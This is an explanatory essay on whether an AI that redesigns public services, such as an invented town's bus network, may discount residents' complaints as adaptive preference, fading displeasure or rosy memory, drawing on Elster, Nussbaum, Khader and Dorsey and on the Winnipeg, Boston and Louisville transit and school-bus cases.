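# When an AI may discount human complaints as adaptation or nostalgia

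## What does it mean to discount a complaint as adaptation or nostalgia?

To discount a complaint is to give it less weight than its face value because of how one thinks it arose. A complaint here is any stated dissatisfaction with a change, whether or not the person wants the change undone. People who live through a change to their work, town or government often say that life was better before, and those who made the change commonly reply that these people are used to the old way, will come to accept the new one, or have forgotten what the old one was really like. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have studied parts of this pattern under names such as adaptive preference (a preference that someone holds partly because other options are, or seem, out of reach), hedonic adaptation (the return of well-being towards its earlier level after a lasting change) and rosy retrospection (remembering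 a period as better than one rated it at the time). These replies need closer scrutiny when an AI plans the change, because the same system may also read the complaints and decide how much they count.

In an invented example, a town hands its bus network to an advanced AI, which redraws the routes and the timetable. The average journey falls from 34 minutes to 28, but in a survey, 40% of riders say the old service was better. Both figures are accurate, and the AI has to decide how to interpret the survey result.

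These riders may be right about their own trips, a possibility to consider before any psychological explanation. If 60% of riders now save 14 minutes and the other 40% lose 6, the average still falls by 6 minutes. The average can also fall without any trip getting shorter. Suppose a fifth of riders used to travel for 58 minutes and everyone else for 28, for an average of 34. If that fifth stops taking the bus, the average drops to 28.

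Both patterns are plausible. Winnipeg, Canada, replaced its whole bus network in June 2025, using human planners and no AI. The City of Winnipeg's *How rider feedback is helping shape Winnipeg Transit’s evolving network* (2026) admits that some riders will inevitably find the new system less convenient. Some riders also seem to have stopped taking the bus. The news outlet The Narwhal put weekday boardings at about 178,500 in the last four months of 2025, down from just over 207,000 a year earlier, though these are the city's own estimates and its planners distrust them.

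### Three arguments for giving the 40% less weight

Suppose the AI has checked individual trips and still thinks the complaints overstate the case against the new network. It has three arguments available, which people tend to run together in ordinary talk:

- The old service shaped what these riders want. They chose flats, jobs and doctors along the old routes, so their wish to have those routes back is weak evidence about which network is better. This is a claim about authority. The want is real, but it should not carry its usual weight.
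- Their displeasure will fade. They are cross now and will be fine in a year. This is a claim about duration.
- They misremember the old service. The buses they miss were late, cold and full. This is a claim about accuracy.

None of these claims implies another. A rider can remember the old bus timetable accurately and still mind its loss ten years later, while another can misremember the old service and forget about the change within months.

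They also need different evidence. To show that the riders' wants lack authority, the AI would need a history of those wants and a reason why that history should count against them. The usual illustration is the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used it to describe people who stop wanting what they cannot have. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, presents his account alongside several rival accounts. Data can supply the history but not the reason, because practically every want has a history, including the wants of the 60% who did not complain. Robeyns also cites the philosopher Serene Khader's warning that outsiders risk mistaking a hard constraint for a state of mind. For example, a rider who seems sentimental about her old stop may have a bad knee and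 a new stop that is 400 metres further away.

The claim that displeasure will fade is a forecast. Testing it requires asking the same riders at several dates, including those who have since stopped taking the bus. A fall in complaints is not an adequate substitute, because it may reflect improvements to the service rather than riders getting used to it. Winnipeg received 2,895 comments, complaints and concerns in July 2025, the first full month of its new bus network. A year into the network, the figure was down to 188. In between, the city extended evening service, moved stops, added trips on busy routes and widened the zones for on-request buses, and officials themselves read the drop as a sign that the repairs were working.

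Forecasts of this kind can also slide from one group of people to another. Bjorn Radstrom, who designed the Winnipeg network, did expect a period of adjustment, as CTV News (2025) reported. Part of the lag he described, though, was the time it would take people with newly better service to notice it and try it, and he expected some existing riders to quit altogether. If the newcomers arrive, ridership recovers, and the people who complained may be as unhappy as ever. (Ridership had in fact begun to dip before the overhaul, so the new network may not explain all of the loss either.)

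An inbox also isn't a good measure of how many people are unhappy at any one date. Abas (2025), in *Transit overhaul's first month a bumpy ride*, quotes Radstrom's estimate that about one commendation for every 100 complaints is normal, and that after the change both came in at 10 or 15 times the old rate. Complaints would therefore far outnumber commendations even in a good year, which is a reason for the invented town to run a survey more than once.

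To check whether people remember the past accurately, an AI needs records from before the change. It can use delay logs to find out whether the old buses ran on time, but to learn whether riders enjoyed them more, it would need ratings that the same riders gave back then. Many complaints are about the present and don't depend on memory, such as a rider's complaint that she now waits in the rain at a stop with no shelter.

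In August 2023 the school district in Louisville, Kentucky, introduced new bus routes from AlphaRoute, a vendor that, according to Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner (2023), had advertised its connections to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The local television station WDRB reported that parents were phoning officials before term began about unsafe or missing stops. At least one driver later blamed software that used AI to generate the routes. On the first day some young children got home as late as 10 p.m., and the district then cancelled classes for more than a week. PBS's *Kentucky school district's bus route meltdown draws public outrage, calls for change* (2023) reports that district officials said the plan had created too steep a learning curve for the system. A 248-page audit, which WDRB also covered, found fault with both the district and the vendor, including a reliance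 on "gut feelings" about how many pupils would ride. Some children had no bus stop, and getting used to the plan would not have given them one.

### Deferring, correcting and overriding

How much weight a complaint deserves is one decision. What to do about it is another, and the AI has three broad responses.

The AI defers when it treats the complaint as decisive and brings back the old routes, or at least the ones people miss. It corrects when it answers the complaint openly with facts or reasons and leaves the decision with the people affected. For example, it might publish before-and-after times for every trip, acknowledge which ones got longer, and let the town choose between the two networks. It overrides when it keeps the new network, or extends it to the night buses, while the 40% still object.

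In December 2017, Boston's public schools released new start times produced by an algorithm from MIT. Parents protested, and the district deferred to them. WGBH (2017) reported that same month that it would shelve the plan because the changes had disrupted family schedules more than officials intended. Pittsburgh, by contrast, approved a plan in November 2026 to cut its bus network from 95 routes to 87 despite the plan's unpopularity (Whalen, 2026, *Pittsburgh approves ‘enormously unpopular’ bus route overhaul*).

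Winnipeg tried to correct riders who complained about its new bus network, with mixed success. The City of Winnipeg's *Myth-busting Winnipeg Transit's new bus network* denies that the city cut any service hours. Yet by The Narwhal's count, the number of bus trips late on weekday nights fell by nearly half. Both can be true, because the city had moved hours around within the same total. But the total doesn't answer a rider who complained about the last bus home, and to their credit, officials concede on the same page that the hours of service are too short on some routes. The city still overrode the riders' objections to the network as a whole. The mayor told Global News that the new network was the right decision and that the city would keep adjusting it.

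Discounting a complaint is easy to confuse with overriding it. An AI could accept that all of the 40% are worse off and still keep the new network because other riders gain more, which would be overriding without discounting. It could also believe that the complaints are pure nostalgia and restore the old routes anyway because the buses belong to the town. So even with a perfect argument for discounting the complaints, the AI would still need to explain why the decision is its to make before overriding them.

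Deferring is also difficult because some of the 40% may not be asking for anything. "The old service was better" is not a request. In *Can't Complain*, Norlock (2017) observes that philosophers have mostly condemned complaining or approved of it only when it aims to put something right, and she rejects the prohibition on complaining. The philosopher Agnes Callard distinguishes protesting to demand what is due from venting to seek sympathy, and argues that the same question underlies both: why is this happening to me? If she is right, some riders want an explanation before they want a change in service, and an AI that silently restored route 12 would misunderstand them about as badly as one that ignored them.

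It is less clear whether explanation would win people over. Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, co-signed an article criticising the Boston plan but had second thoughts after meeting the algorithm's designers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* (2018), he argues that people who understood the algorithm's aims (teenagers' sleep, young children home before dark, lower costs, a fairer spread of start times) would have agreed that the new schedule was better overall. The law professor Ellen Goodman, in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), also thinks more explanation might have helped, but accepts that too many families may have found the change unacceptable however well it was explained. Boston dropped the plan too quickly to find out. A well-meaning AI will be inclined to think, as Ito did, that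 the 40% would agree if they understood.

### Better in what sense?

The riders say the old service was "better", and the AI's planners presumably think the new one is, but they may mean different things by the word. Well-being is what ultimately makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families, a division that *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) traces to Derek Parfit's 1984 work. Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people, and that their goodness does not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire.

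One of the 40% might be a woman who rode the same direct bus for years, usually with the same neighbours. A hedonist would treat her complaint as a report of how her days feel. If she is as cheerful as before by next winter, her loss is limited to the months in between. The argument that displeasure fades is strongest on this view. A desire theorist would say she is worse off for as long as she wants the direct bus and does not have it, however cheerful she is. An objective list theorist would treat her complaint more like testimony and ask whether she has lost something on the list, which may be her time with the neighbours rather than the bus itself.

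A popular refinement of desire theories holds that a person's well-being depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* supports it with the example of an orphan raised in a monastery, who chooses to stay a monk because he has no conception of life outside as a cook or a gardener. An AI could easily treat the bus riders like the monk, reasoning that they know only the old network and would want the new one if fully informed. An objection in the same article applies here. If a rider would want the new bus when fully informed but does not want it now, giving it to her satisfies no desire she actually has. Anyone who insists that it benefits her anyway is relying on an objective list theory of well-being, and ought to defend the list.

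That defence has some force, but critics call such lists élitist because they allow a thing to be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid theory in which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. The encyclopedia adds that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself. One could be certain that the new buses are better for her and still hold that nobody may impose them on her.

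### Experience, fairness and not having been asked

The survey in the example combines all unhappy riders into one figure, which probably mixes different kinds of complaints. Boston's parents voiced at least three kinds.

Many complained about what daily life would be like, since some elementary schools were to move from a 9:30 start to 7:15 and some families faced three different bus schedules. Journey times address only part of such complaints. Winnipeg's riders objected to crowded buses, extra transfers and longer walks to the stop, as well as longer commutes. Real gains in speed can leave these other problems unresolved. *NYC bus network redesign speeds up Queens buses* (Whalen, 2026) reports that after the redesign, local buses ran 1.7% faster on weekdays and some riders saved up to 18 minutes, but those figures don't show whether a given passenger gets a seat. Orly Linovski, who teaches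 city planning at the University of Manitoba, similarly said that Winnipeg's passenger counts don't show what riding the bus is like, and she suggested surveying riders and non-riders.

Other complaints were about fairness. Under Boston's old timetable, white pupils were the only group in which the 8-to-9 a.m. start was the most common one, at 39%. The plan would have given that slot to around 54% of pupils in every major racial and ethnic group. Ito recalls that nearly all the parents in a photograph of the protest were white, in a school system where white families made up about 15%. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households have less slack and would find it harder to rearrange their lives, so the complaints were not simply white families defending an advantage. In the invented town, the AI would need to know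 who the 40% are. The average could be 28 minutes even if night-shift cleaners had been made worse off to give everyone else a faster ride, and that would be just as unfair after the cleaners stopped being angry about it.

Finally, some people complained that nobody had really asked them. Boston's officials could point to 17 community meetings and about 10,000 people reached, but Goodman argues that the consultations never made clear how the new start times would change pupils' days. Families found out when the schedule was published, nine months before it was due to start. One of their signs read "Students are not widgets." A rider with this complaint might be happy with her new bus. Shaped wants, fading displeasure and faulty memory have little bearing on her objection. If the AI consulted no one before it redrew the routes, she is right about that, however long her journey takes.

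## Does a preference count for less because circumstances shaped it?

Suppose the AI discounts a rider's wish to have route 12 back because the old network shaped that wish. Philosophers have argued over this kind of reasoning for decades, mostly in cases involving people far worse off than bus riders. Its modern form comes from Jon Elster, who wrote a chapter on sour grapes for Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982).

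### The fox and the grapes

Elster was arguing with utilitarians, who hold that the right policy is the one that produces the most welfare. Many of them, especially economists, measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, the fox in the fable loses nothing if someone fences off the vine, because he thinks the grapes are sour and doesn't want them. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them. Elster therefore asks why satisfying people's wants should decide what is just, when those wants may come from a process that settles the choice in advance.

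A preference can follow circumstances without being adaptive in Elster's sense, and much of his chapter separates adaptation from things that resemble it, such as learning. Imagine a farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer life there. If he has found out what the city has to offer, he will go on preferring it even after he moves back to the farm. If he has merely got used to it, his preference will flip again when he returns. In that case, a utilitarian who can rank options but cannot add up amounts of satisfaction gets no answer at all, since the city wins while he lives in the city and the farm wins while he lives on the farm. (The test isn't foolproof. As Elster points out, some addictions are irreversible too.)

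Adaptation also differs from manipulation. Rulers may benefit when their subjects want very little, but on Elster's account the subjects reduce their own desires because permanent frustration is hard to live with.

Elster mainly contrasts adaptation with deliberate character planning. Someone who notices that a want is making her miserable can set out to change it, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. Adaptation, by contrast, is a causal process that goes on, in his words, "behind my back". In his example, a man in an imperfect marriage may drift into dwelling on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he may make a point of cultivating what is good in the woman who accepted him. Either will relieve the tension. Elster thinks adaptation usually lowers people's opinion of what they can't have, often more than necessary, while planning usually raises their opinion of what they can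 have. He also thinks that planning is compatible with autonomy and adaptation is not, and he explains what has gone wrong with the fox as a loss of autonomy.

Elster tentatively offers a formal test for it. Suppose there are two sets of available options, and xP₁y and xP₂y mean that a person prefers x to y when she has the first set and the second set, respectively. Her preferences pass if there is no pair of options for which xP₁y and yP₂x. When her options change, she may become indifferent between two options she used to rank, or start to rank two she was indifferent between, but she may not reverse a ranking. For example, a fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries has no reason to reverse that ranking because grapes are out of reach. Elster's grimmer example of a reversal is a free man who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, would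 rather be a guard than be free.

The test isn't enough on its own, because learning can also reverse a ranking. Someone who has lived with both options may have excellent reasons to reverse her ranking of them. Elster accepts that one would still have to know how the reversal came about, and he concludes that ethics needs history.

### Contentment in very bad conditions

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were concerned with people who lack food, health or safety and don't object. In their introduction to the 1982 collection *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, Sen and Bernard Williams argue that a thing can be valuable even if nobody desires it. A person under a severely oppressive regime, for example, may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience that would lead her to desire it. If deprived people limit their desires to what seems attainable, a government that goes by those desires will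 underestimate their deprivation.

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), by the philosopher Jessica Begon, cites Sen's figures from Bengal, which show how far people's complaints can differ from their actual condition. In 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although the widows had more malnutrition and related illnesses. A government that allotted medical care according to complaints would have treated the men first. These are ratings of health, so they are better evidence of low expectations than of desires reduced to fit circumstances, but the practical danger is much the same.

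In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked in an Indian brick kiln. Later writers return to her case most often. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. At home, Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself, while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest about this. On Nussbaum's reading, she saw no point in getting upset about things that would never change, and she seemed to have no sense that anyone was wronging her. Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. After that they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

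Nussbaum rejects what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that existing preferences settle what is just. On that view, she argues, Jayamma's wages are fine as long as Jayamma accepts them. But Nussbaum is also wary of what she calls platonism, the opposite extreme, which holds that what people want has no bearing on what is good for them. A platonist would give no weight to the fact that the women in Andhra Pradesh are happy with the changes and wouldn't choose to go back.

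In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, the philosopher Baber (2017) doubts that Jayamma's preferences adapted to anything. Baber distinguishes desire, which she treats as a felt craving, from preference, which is a disposition to choose one thing over another if both are on offer. Jayamma doesn't crave a better job because she has good reason to think she can't get one, but she would take one if someone offered it. On Baber's account, Jayamma ranks a better job without frustration first, her present job without frustration second, and her present job with frustration last. Since the first is out of reach, she sensibly picks the second. Baber argues that the fox's preference never changed either, because he was always ready to jump for the grapes if they came within reach. He just stopped yearning for them, with some help from self-deception.

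Baber complains that Nussbaum never discussed with these women what rights they believed they had, and calls her account of Jayamma's state of mind highly speculative. That is fair, but Baber's claim that Jayamma would eagerly take a better job is also a guess, though a more plausible one that someone could test by making the offer. The case of the women in Andhra Pradesh doesn't settle the matter, because both philosophers can explain it. Nussbaum thinks the programme changed what the women wanted, while Baber thinks they learned from it about options they would have preferred from the beginning.

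Baber's argument supports Khader's warning about mistaking a hard constraint for a state of mind, but Baber accepts that adaptation does occur. She thinks it is rarer than the literature suggests, and that most of the women the literature describes need more options rather than better preferences.

### Where the fault might lie

Suppose that some people really have come to prefer less because less was all they could get. What is wrong with their preferences?

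Elster argues that adaptive preferences are bad because they aren't autonomous, but he admits that he can't define autonomy and can only list ways of losing it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because Elster then treats autonomy as whatever remains after one removes adaptive preferences and their like. The fault also can't simply be that adaptation is unconscious, because people come to want food and sleep without planning to, and nobody thinks their autonomy suffers.

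A preference can also fit a person's higher-order preferences, meaning her preferences about what to prefer, without being autonomous. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and she also wants to be rid of that rebellious feeling. If she suppresses it, she will hardly be freer, even though her preferences will then match her higher-order ones.

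Colburn proposes that a person is autonomous when she decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly, and that covert influence prevents this. An influence is covert when it can explain a person's preference only as long as she doesn't know that it does. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting some. They believe that they want ice cream because it is nice. If they learned about the trick, they would either find another reason for wanting it or come to see the craving as alien. Likewise, the fox can't go on thinking that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason for thinking so is that they are too high up. Character planning isn't covert, because the planner knows she is doing it.

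Colburn's account is a clear improvement on Elster's, and he acknowledges that it only works for people who share his idea of autonomy. It also covers fewer preferences than one might expect, because many don't depend on anything being hidden from the person who has them. Many people can say openly that they stopped wanting something when they found they couldn't have it, and stay content.

Donald Bruckner thinks it is a mistake to emphasize how people acquired their preferences. His *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates these from the bad ones. According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Bruckner considers an adaptive preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it.

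Breakey, who defends a good deal of adaptation, gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make money from her talent. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. Taking tennis away from her would be a real loss, even though her preference has such a bad origin. Friedman's housewife is a harder case for Bruckner's test. She might examine her wish to obey and endorse it wholeheartedly, because she would judge it by standards she learned from the same upbringing. One possible response to such cases is to look at what the person prefers instead of how she reasons about it.

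Nussbaum judges adapted preferences by their content. She points out that plenty of adaptation is harmless or even good. A child gives up wanting to fly like a bird, and an adult gives up the dream of being the world's best opera singer, perhaps without noticing. Jayamma's case differs, on this view, because of what she accepts. Nussbaum's capabilities approach holds that justice requires giving everyone certain central opportunities, such as health, bodily integrity and the chance to plan one's own life. A preference to go without one of them doesn't count when a society settles its basic principles, however the person came by it.

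*What are Adaptive Preferences?* discusses at length Elizabeth Barnes's objection that Nussbaum's theory misjudges disabled people. Many disabled people flourish and prefer the lives they have. If a physical disability means lacking something on Nussbaum's list, her theory must treat their preference as a coping mechanism and ignore it. Begon adds that the approach risks being circular, because Nussbaum draws up the list with the help of people whose preferences are reliable, and then judges whether people's preferences are reliable by whether they value what is on the list.

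Begon, replying on Nussbaum's behalf, distinguishes between a preference as evidence of what would be good for a person and as evidence of what she is owed. A Bengali widow who would rather feed her children than eat may be entirely rational, because she may love them more than herself or expect them to look after her later. Her preference is then a good guide to her interests, but it gives no reason to send the doctor to the widowers first. So a government can set a preference aside when it decides who is entitled to what, without suggesting that the woman who holds it is confused. Begon thinks Barnes is wrong to say that the capabilities approach must exclude disabled people's preferences wholesale, but she also thinks that some of those preferences, like some of everyone else's, are a poor guide to entitlements.

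Rosa Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, notes that Nussbaum never explicitly defines adaptive preferences, relying instead on striking examples. Nussbaum does respect people in one way, because her list names opportunities that a government must offer and that anyone may decline. But if a person's considered idea of a good life rejects something on the list, the state attaches no value to her view. Terlazzo regards that as a failure of respect, even if nobody forces the person to do anything.

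Serene Khader tries to keep what is right in both approaches. She counts a preference as inappropriately adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing and the person formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing. A monk's preference for celibacy doesn't qualify if he comes from a comfortable background, and neither does a poor woman's preference for something that is good for her. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Khader also argues against treating inappropriately adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy. She thinks some theories of autonomy lead to implausible conclusions, and others to objectionable ways of changing people's minds. Treating deprived people as deficient in autonomy also makes it easier to stop listening to them.

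### Is adaptation a red herring?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks the attention to adaptation is a mistake. He takes no side on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, but he argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive.

His argument begins with a sceptical challenge. Nearly everybody adjusts what they want to what they can get, and this is usually harmless. For example, a woman with a sweet tooth learns that she has diabetes, and within a year she has lost her taste for cake because she could no longer have it, perhaps without noticing the change. No sensible host would discount her preference and serve her cake anyway. If nothing is wrong with her preference, then adaptation can't be a fault by itself, and anyone who discounts other preferences as adaptations has to say what else is wrong with them.

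A proposed answer has to pass two tests. Under the explanatory test, it must account for what seems wrong in the cases that made people worry, such as Jayamma's. Under the red herring test, adaptation must be relevant to that explanation. Adaptation could be present but irrelevant, as a car's make is when a Chevrolet won't start because its battery is flat. A Ford with a flat battery wouldn't start either, and the Chevrolet will run with a new battery.

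Covert influence is a problematic explanation for both. By Nussbaum's own account, Jayamma knew that she didn't waste energy on yearning because things weren't going to change, so covert influence doesn't explain the most famous case. It does explain what is wrong with the fox's preference, but it explains what is wrong with the cinema audience's craving for ice cream equally well. That audience had lost no options, so the fault the two preferences share must come from the covertness rather than from adaptation.

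The idea that adaptive preferences are irrational has the same problem. Breakey, following Bruckner, argues that the fox is irrational because he concludes that the grapes are sour with no evidence about how they taste. That would be a mistake whatever had caused it. Jayamma didn't make this mistake, since she was probably right about her prospects.

Nussbaum's explanation does much better on the first test. If everyone should have bodily health and fair treatment at work, it is clear why contentment without them shouldn't settle the matter. But her explanation fails the red herring test. A rich man who ruins his health out of vanity, with every alternative open to him, has a preference that conflicts with the same basic good as that of a woman who accepts hunger because she has never known anything else. Nussbaum also says that a habitual preference counts if it is for the items on her list,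 but not if it is against them. Since both preferences are habitual, the difference must come from their content.

### Can Khader answer?

Khader's definition looks like the best answer because it covers both a preference's content and its history. It gives no reason to discount the preference of the diabetic, since giving up cake is good for her, or of the child who no longer expects to fly. The remaining question is what the history adds if we already know that a preference conflicts with flourishing.

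Suppose two women eat last and least in their households. One grew up in poverty in a family that fed the men first. The other grew up with plenty and took up fasting in her thirties. If they are equally malnourished, the harm to their health is the same. The first woman's situation is worse in another respect, because her family, and perhaps her society, treated her unjustly. That would be true even if she hated every missed meal. Neither the harm nor the injustice depends on her preference having adapted to her circumstances.

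Khader has a good reply, though it answers a slightly different question. She assumes that people generally want to flourish. When someone in bad conditions prefers something that harms her, it is therefore reasonable to suspect that the conditions are responsible and that she might choose differently in better ones. The rich man had every alternative and chose badly anyway, so there is less reason to expect that a wider choice would change his mind. The history helps to predict which preferences would change if circumstances did, and that matters a great deal to an aid agency deciding where to start a conversation. (Khader has a procedure for that conversation.)

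Dorsey can accept all of this. If one year's Chevrolets left the factory with bad batteries, a mechanic has good reason to check the battery first when one of them won't start. But if the battery is fine, the make of the car is no reason to replace it. Khader's second condition is likewise evidence that something may be wrong with a preference, rather than a fault in itself. Her first condition, that the preference conflicts with flourishing, is what would make it faulty. That condition needs its own defence against people like Barnes and Terlazzo, who doubt that outsiders can be trusted to list what flourishing requires.

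### What the AI would still have to show

Dorsey seems to be right on the main point. Calling a preference adaptive says something about where it came from, and it takes a further fault to discredit it. For the rider who wants route 12 back, the AI has so far reported only the make of the car. (Elster built his theory to explain contentment, so whether it reaches complaints like hers at all is a further problem.)

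The AI might go on to allege several faults. She may wrongly think that the new bus doesn't run on Sundays. That would be a good reason to give her complaint less weight, but it would be just as good a reason if she had moved to the town last week and the old network had shaped nothing about her. The AI might instead claim that the direct bus is bad for her, say because she walks too little. It would then need a theory of what is good for people and a reason to trust that theory over her judgement, and her twenty years on route 12 provide neither. Or it might object that restoring the route would leave the night-shift cleaners without a bus. This is a serious objection, but it concerns what she is owed. As with Begon's widows, her preference is still evidence of what would be good for her.

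Her history could even make her preference count for more. If she chose her flat and her job to suit the direct bus, the old network shaped her life as well as her preference, and losing the bus harms her more than it would harm someone who had never relied on it.

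## Do adaptive preferences discredit complaints or only contentment?

It is odd to accuse the rider who wants route 12 back of adaptation, because the people in the standard cases don't complain. Jayamma put up with her wages, few of the Bengali widows reported poor health, and the fox walked away from the vine. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) contains a version of his essay that opens with La Fontaine's telling of the fable, in which the fox is almost dying of hunger yet declares the grapes fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking, "Fit-il pas mieux que de se plaindre?" (Didn't he do better than complain?)

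It is sensible for the fox to stop wanting grapes he can't reach. Breakey points out that people who keep wanting what they can't get are anxious beforehand and disappointed when they fail, and that the wanting itself can hurt. But the fox's calm doesn't give whoever fenced off the vine a reason to keep the fence. The philosopher Richard Holton notes in a preface to Elster's book that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however good he is at making the best of things.

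So the theory is mainly a reason to distrust satisfaction. Elster argues that if a person wants to do many things she isn't free to do, her circumstances probably haven't shaped her wants in general. But one may suspect adaptation when the best option a person has is also the best she can imagine. By that standard, the AI has more reason to question the riders who can't imagine a better network than the ones who want a bus that no longer runs.

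All the riders are also under pressure to accept the new buses, because frustration is unpleasant and they have to ride them either way. A complaint made despite this pressure deserves more weight than an equally confident statement of contentment, much as testimony counts for more when it goes against the witness's interests.

Complaints about things people can't have are an exception, because they can themselves be adaptations, like the fox's complaint that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose the new express bus doesn't stop in a rider's neighbourhood, and she says that it is a horrible bus that nobody should want to take. That could well be sour grapes, and the AI could reasonably doubt her judgment of the express. Giving her a stop would test this, because on Breakey's account people easily drop this kind of scorn once the thing is within reach.

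### Wants that fitted the old conditions

The best argument for discounting complaints is that people may have adapted to the old conditions, so that the change now frustrates wants those conditions produced. Someone who had to work 60 hours a week may have learned to despise leisure, and someone who grew up with shortages may have made a virtue of thrift and find plenty vulgar. If their old contentment was suspect, a complaint that rests on the same wants looks suspect too. Elster, discussing a farm labourer who moves to the city, quotes Sen to the effect that how much a reluctance to move should count depends partly on how far moving would change the person's tastes.

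This is a good argument. A complaint about the new situation shows that the person hasn't adapted to it, but she may still have adapted to the old one.

The argument doesn't extend to privilege. A man may object to the new bus network because the old bus started in his street and he always got a seat. His preference isn't adaptive in Elster's sense, because he got used to having more than other people rather than to going without. If his seat left passengers further down the line worse off, that is a reason not to restore it, whatever he is used to.

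Work is a more serious case. Cholbi (2018), in *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, considers a future in which paid work is a much smaller part of people's lives. He accepts that the transition could be traumatic because employment is central to people's identities, but he treats the desire for work as adaptive, as his title indicates. Lewis (2018), in *Beyond the work-centred society*, welcomes this as a challenge to politicians who assume that people's lives lose their meaning when they lose their work.

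Whether the argument succeeds depends on who is objecting. Suppose the AI in the invented town also replaced Paul and Ines, who drew up the bus timetables by hand. The town pays them both their full salary for life, but both say they want their old jobs back. Paul took the job at 18 because it was the only one available, and over 30 years he came to believe that a person without work is worthless. Ines turned down better-paid offers because she loved working out how to schedule 40 buses over one narrow bridge.

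The AI can't dismiss Ines's complaint as adaptation. Elster reasons that if someone wants to do something, is free to do it and knows she is free not to, then necessity hasn't shaped her desire. The salary doesn't make up for her loss, since it was never what she valued most. She could keep drawing timetables at home, but the buses wouldn't follow them. The town may still be right to use the better timetable, but it should count her loss against that choice.

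Paul fits the argument much better. With real alternatives, he might never have cared so much about having a job, and he may yet stop caring. But automation has only taken the job away. Unless he also has something else worth doing, one narrow set of options has replaced another. Suppose he says two years later that he is happy at home. If the AI dismissed his complaint because he comes to want whatever he can get, it must discount this approval just as much and find some other way to show that he is better off.

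Paul and Ines might send the town the same letter. To tell their cases apart, the AI would have to know what else each could have done.

### Wanting something because it is gone

A person can also want something partly because it is out of reach. Elster calls this counteradaptive preference formation, and his example is someone who would rather live in London when he is in Paris, and in Paris when he is in London. It is the closest thing in his theory to longing for what is gone. He asks whether such a person loses anything by being kept from what he wants, and whether he would gain anything by getting it if he would then stop wanting it. Still, Elster finds these preferences less troubling than adaptive ones, because a person who gets over a craving for whatever he lacks becomes both freer and happier, while one who stops adapting may become freer but more miserable.

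The rider's longing for route 12 would be counteradaptive if she had preferred other buses while it ran and would prefer them again as soon as it came back. If she liked route 12 best then and still does, the route's absence can't explain her preference.

Preferences that shift toward whatever is scarce can do damage. Elster borrows an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, which can be restated with buses. A town runs 4 buses an hour by day and 12 in the evening. One resident always wants more buses at whichever time has fewer. He therefore welcomes a change to 6 by day and 4 in the evening, then to 2 and 6, and then to 3 and 2. He has approved all three changes, which together cut the sum of the day and evening rates from 16 to 5.

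The example also works in reverse. A very conservative resident starts with 3 buses by day and 2 in the evening, and she objects only to cuts in whichever service has more buses. She objects to a change to 2 and 6, because the daytime buses drop from 3 to 2. Once she is used to that, she objects to 6 and 4, because the evening buses drop from 6 to 4, and later to 4 and 12, because the daytime buses drop again. If the town overrules her each time, she ends up with more than three times as many buses, despite having complained at every step. Elster considers this kind of conservatism similar to adaptation. This is the clearest case for discounting a complaint, though it depends on the town ending up with more of both kinds of bus.

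### Were people better off before the Industrial Revolution?

Elster's longest example is industrialisation, which changed what people wanted as well as how they lived. Historians have argued for generations over whether it made ordinary British people better off. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, by the economist Clark Nardinelli, reports that real income per person doubled between 1760 and 1860. The share going to the poorest 65% fell from about 29% to 25%, but their average income still rose by over 70%. It is less clear whether living standards improved between 1790 and 1840, when growth was slow enough that rising inequality and squalid cities could have cancelled it out.

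Elster agrees that wages, health and employment matter, but he adds that wants may have risen faster than the means of satisfying them. He compares pre-industrial life, industrial life, and a more prosperous industrial life that people can't have yet. People with pre-industrial wants prefer pre-industrial life. People with industrial wants prefer industrial life to pre-industrial life, and the more prosperous life to both. He also supposes that people were more satisfied before industrialization.

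In an invented example, pre-industrial people score their own life 10. Industrial people score theirs 8, but they would score the old life 3 and the more prosperous one 12. People were happier before industrialization, but industrial people would be miserable if they went back.

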